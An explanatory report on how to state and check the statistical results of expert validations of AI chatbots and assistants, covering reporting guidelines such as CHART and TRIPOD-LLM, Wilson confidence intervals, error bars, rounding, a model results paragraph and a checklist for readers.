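Among papers that gave a panel size, 32% used three raters, the most common number, and 20% used two. Samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 items, with a median of 170. The 9% includes any paper that gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for its human marks, so the share that gave a confidence interval may be smaller.

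These figures probably overstate how much the papers reported, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however inadequate. They studied only papers on systems that write free text of some length, the kind of output that experts usually mark in a validation. Their coding was only moderately consistent. On yes-or-no questions, the three assistants agreed with the two lead authors 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, and this check used only five papers. The percentages are therefore rough, but errors of that size would not raise 9% to a majority.

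Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The cost of experts can't explain this, since only 13% of the papers used human ratings and most scored at least some answers by exact matching. A missing interval is normal and does not suggest that somebody is hiding a weak result, but readers often have to calculate the interval themselves.

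### What the guidelines ask for

The most relevant guidelines come from health research, but little in them depends on medicine. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. They developed it after reviewing 137 studies of chatbots that give health advice. Fewer than 40% of those studies reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

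CHART asks authors to define the reference standard that a successful answer has to meet (item 7a) and to explain how they judged the answers, including how many evaluators there were, their characteristics, and whether they knew which chatbot they were marking (item 7b). It also asks authors to explain how they chose the sample size (item 8) and to describe the statistical analysis, including any test of whether the chatbot repeats its answers (item 9a). Item 10 covers the results, the nature of each departure from the reference standard, and any harmful, biased or misleading answers.

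No item on the checklist mentions confidence intervals. They appear only in a companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), which explains each item and tells authors always to give one with the main result. It also tells them to explain how they handled missing data and, if they planned for unusable answers, to state the sample size before and after that allowance. But its own invented example reports correct advice in "58/60 patient cases" without the interval, which is 89% to 99% by the Wilson method. Authors who use only the checklist, or copy the example, will probably leave the interval out.

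The example is also inconsistent about harm. Two surgeons thought that one of the wrong answers could have caused considerable harm by delaying an operation, but the entry under harmful answers states that the study found none. The companion paper warns that its examples are not models of good method, but this one shows that a study can fill in every item and still contradict itself. Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a guideline for reporting, not a tool for judging quality, so a study can satisfy the item on blinding, for instance, by stating that it did not blind anyone.

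*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of health research than CHART, from summarising notes to predicting outcomes. Its main checklist is stronger than CHART's on the people who mark the answers, but weaker on blinding and sample size.

| Detail | CHART checklist | TRIPOD-LLM main checklist |
|---|---|---|
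| Markers' number and background | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions to the markers | Not named | Yes |
| Agreement between markers | Not named | Yes |
| Share of items marked by more than one person | Not named | Yes |
| Blinding | Yes | Not named |
| Reason for the sample size | Yes | Not named |
| Types of error | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence interval | Not named | Not named |

TRIPOD-LLM asks authors to discuss how their study's limitations affect statistical uncertainty. A team validating a question-answering system could sensibly use both checklists and also report the confidence interval.

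Language researchers also have the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a template for recording the details of an evaluation by people, which reached version 3.0 in 2025. Mei and colleagues note that a weakness of checklists in general is that authors complete them without outside checks and peer reviewers rarely audit the answers.

Official guidance on testing language models has so far concentrated on automated tests, which software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose and run an automated benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. NIST expects to produce further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international evaluation network, is also about automated tests and excludes the interpretation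 of results.

Bean and colleagues' checklist is also for benchmarks, but several of its items suit an expert validation. These include justifying the sample size, estimating the uncertainty of every main score, describing the human raters and analyzing common errors. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each skipped item. This is a good habit because it lets readers distinguish details that did not apply from those the authors forgot.

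### How to state an interval

When the organisation reports an interval such as "77% to 91%", it should also state how it calculated the interval and what the interval refers to, because the same marks can produce other intervals.

| Part of the statement | Running example |
|---|---|
| Level and method | 95% Wilson interval |
| Unit of analysis | One question with its single answer, 100 in all |
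| Clustering | Few questions share a source, with no effect on the rounded interval |
| Target population | Questions that caseworkers asked between January and June |
| Uncertainty left out | The experts' errors and differences in their severity |

The confidence level matters because a lower one gives a narrower interval. At 90%, the Wilson interval for the same 85 answers runs from 78% to 90%, and a reader who assumes the usual 95% will think the result is more precise than it is.

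The unit of analysis is what the analyst counts as one observation. If two experts each mark the same 100 answers, they produce 200 marks, and entering 200 in the standard formula gives a margin of 4.9 points instead of the 7.0 points given by 100. If the questions come in groups, the organisation should also report the number of groups and the correction it applied for clustering.

A report can make its unit and population clear in a sentence or two. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a 2026 comparison of four chatbots on a urological condition, states that its unit is the response to an individual query. Its 15 queries came from deliberately chosen Google search terms, so it limits its statistical conclusions to those queries. It also says it did no power calculation because it recruited no participants. That reason is less convincing, since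 the number of queries limits precision even when a study recruits no one. If a chatbot answered 13 of 15 randomly drawn queries correctly, the Wilson interval would run from 62% to 96%.

A report should be just as specific about what the interval leaves out. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots on 61 questions and found no overall difference in safety. It reports that its intervals were wide and that every chatbot gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content. It also states that the results describe answers collected over five days and do not establish equal safety or a stable ranking. Such specific limits are much more useful to a hospital than a general remark that "further research is needed", because they rule out conclusions that a hurried reader might draw.

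### Error bars that show standard errors

Charts often show uncertainty as an error bar, a line through each result. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* warns that AI labs very commonly draw this bar one standard error either side of the result. For 85 right answers out of 100, it runs from 81% to 89%. Bars of that width contain the true accuracy only about two-thirds of the time, though many readers assume they are 95% intervals.

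Shorter bars also make differences between systems look more certain. Suppose one system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 77 of a different 100. The 95% interval for the first system's lead runs from about −3 to 19 points, and two equally accurate systems would differ by at least 8 points about 15% of the time. But bars of one standard error run from 81.4% to 88.6% and from 72.8% to 81.2%, so they don't overlap, and the first system looks clearly better.

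The notation "85 ± 3.6" causes the same confusion in text, because the second number could be a standard error or the margin of a 95% interval. A reader might even take it for the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual marks and would be 36 points here. Writing out both ends of the interval avoids the problem. It also suits the Wilson interval, which extends further below this score than above it and so can't be written with a single "±".

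### False decimals

With 100 items, each answer changes the score by a whole percentage point, so the decimal in "85.0%" adds no information and makes the result look more precise than it is. The ends of the interval don't need decimals either, since "77% to 91%" is as useful in practice as "76.7% to 90.7%". Two decimals are plenty for a kappa of 0.56 with an interval from 0.30 to 0.82. For small groups, counts such as "9 of 10 pension questions" are clearer than percentages such as "90% on pensions" because they show how few questions there were.

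The analyst should round only at the end and use the unrounded figures for any decision. If a contract requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 77%, 76.7% fails, even though it appears as 77% in the summary.

Copying every figure from a single analysis file is also safer than retyping it. For their yes-or-no questions, Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 when describing their methods, but 73% and 0.54 in the sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template.

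### What the 95% does not mean

Strictly, only a Bayesian interval can be read as giving a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies between 77% and 91%. Confidence intervals are most often misread this way, but the mistake matters little here because the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the same endpoints. An organisation that wants to state a probability should still report the Bayesian interval and name the prior.

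If a test gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 91%, a second test with 100 new questions would give a score in that range only about 83% of the time, because the second test has its own sampling error. A manager who expects 95% of future scores to fall in the range may conclude from a score of 76% next quarter that the system has deteriorated, but that score alone is not good evidence of it.

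The interval does not apply to each topic separately or account for the experts' mistakes. For a board or a client, it is usually better to write that the results are compatible with an accuracy of about 77% to 91%, and to mention the experts' possible errors in the same sentence.

### A model results paragraph

Mei and colleagues argue that a short passage can hold most of the essential details. The passage below does this for the running example, with invented details where the example gives none.

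> Specialists judged 85 of 100 answers right (85%; 95% Wilson interval 77% to 91%). We drew the questions at random from the 6,240 that caseworkers asked between January and June 2026, and asked version 2.3 of the assistant each one once on 7 September. We chose 100 questions because a margin of about 7 points was enough to decide whether to begin a supervised pilot. We excluded none, although two pairs concerned the same guidance page; allowing for this did not change the rounded interval. An answer was right if it addressed the question and contained no false statement, no unsupported citation and no omission that would probably make the reader act wrongly. We fixed this rule before anyone saw the answers. Two practising tax advisers who had not worked on the assistant marked every answer independently. Both accepted 82 answers and both rejected 8 (agreement 90%; kappa 0.56, 95% interval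 0.30 to 0.82). They disagreed on ten, of which each adviser rejected five, and a third adviser settled these by accepting three. Of the 15 wrong answers, nine had minor faults, five had serious faults and one was dangerous. The interval does not allow for the advisers' mistakes or for differences in strictness between advisers. In a separate check, the same marking procedure caught 14 of 20 planted errors and accepted 49 of 50 answers known to be right. If it performs equally well on real answers, accuracy is about 81%, give or take 13 points.

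Reports usually say instead that "the system is 85% accurate, as validated by experts". That could describe 17 right answers out of 20, with an interval from 64% to 95%, or 850 out of 1,000, with an interval from 83% to 87%. It also leaves out whether the questions came from caseworkers or the sales team, that the experts disagreed on ten answers, and that one wrong answer was dangerous. "Validated by experts" is also misleading because it suggests that the experts approved the system, when they only marked its answers and rejected 15 of them.

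A summary or slide can report the result in two sentences and leave the full account for an appendix: "Specialists judged 85 of 100 randomly chosen answers correct. Accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between 77% and 91%, or lower if the specialists missed errors."

### A checklist for readers

Anyone judging a validation can use the following list. The right-hand column suggests what to do if a detail is missing or unsatisfactory.

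| Look for | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The number of items and the number right | Ask for them, since a percentage alone gives no idea of precision |
| How the organisation chose the questions | Apply the accuracy only to the questions in the test |
| The system's version and the date of the answers | Ask whether the version now on offer is the same |
| A rule for a right answer, fixed before marking | Assume that a different reasonable rule could move the result |
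| The experts' number, background and stake in the result | Ask for an outsider to re-mark a random sample |
| Marking without sight of other marks or grader scores | Treat the agreement as too high |
| How many answers both experts accepted, both rejected and split on | Give little weight to a high percent agreement |
| The rule for settling splits | Count all the splits as wrong, then all as right, and compare |
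| An interval with its level and method | Calculate a Wilson interval from the counts |
| Repeated questions or shared sources | Treat the interval as too narrow |
| The number of discarded questions and the reasons | Recalculate with the discarded questions counted as wrong |
| The kinds of error and the harm they could do | Do not assume that the wrong answers were harmless |
| A check on the experts' own errors | Read the accuracy as the share of answers that these experts accepted |

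Several of these checks take only a minute. For example, if a decision based on the model paragraph would be the same at 82% as at 92%, the reader can ignore how the third adviser settled the ten splits.

The source of the questions deserves the most attention, because no calculation can correct for a supplier choosing questions that favor its product. A missing confidence interval is the easiest fault to fix, as long as the counts are reported.

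### When the answers are confidential

Many organisations can't publish the questions and answers because they contain details about patients or clients, or material that belongs to someone else. CHART asks authors to provide all of a chatbot's answers, and its companion paper says those who can't should report this as a major limitation. Authors who can share only part of their data should explain why.

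Much of the evidence contains no confidential text, so the organisation can usually release the protocol, the marking guide with its rulings, and the analysis code. It can also publish a file with one row per item, giving each expert's original mark, the final mark, the severity of any fault, and codes for the topic and source document. Another analyst can use this file to recalculate the accuracy, the agreement and the confidence interval, including any allowance for clustering.

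A file of coded results can still identify someone. In a small hospital, staff may recognise a patient from a single row coded as a dangerous answer about a rare childhood cancer. The organisation should merge categories that contain only a few items and leave out exact dates.

Readers also need to know what the errors were like. According to the companion paper to CHART, a report should state at least how often answers departed from the standard, in what way and how seriously. An invented example of each kind of error, such as "The answer gave last year's threshold" for a tax question, can show specialists what went wrong without exposing a real case.

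Reported results and confidence intervals do not let outsiders check whether the experts marked correctly. To address this, the organisation can ask an independent specialist to sign a confidentiality agreement and re-mark 20 or 30 answers, then publish how often the specialist agreed with the final marks. The organisation should choose these answers at random, because a hand-picked sample would prove little.

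An evaluation team can show that it did not change the questions after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before the system answers anything. The hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recalculate, and it changes if a single character in the file changes. An auditor who later gets access to the file can use the hash to confirm that the file is the original, but the hash does not show whether the questions were well chosen.

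Even when nothing is confidential, publishing every question would spoil the set for later tests, so Bean and colleagues advise keeping some items back. An organisation could publish a random 20 of its 100 questions, with their answers and marks, to show readers the standard the experts applied, and keep the other 80 private.
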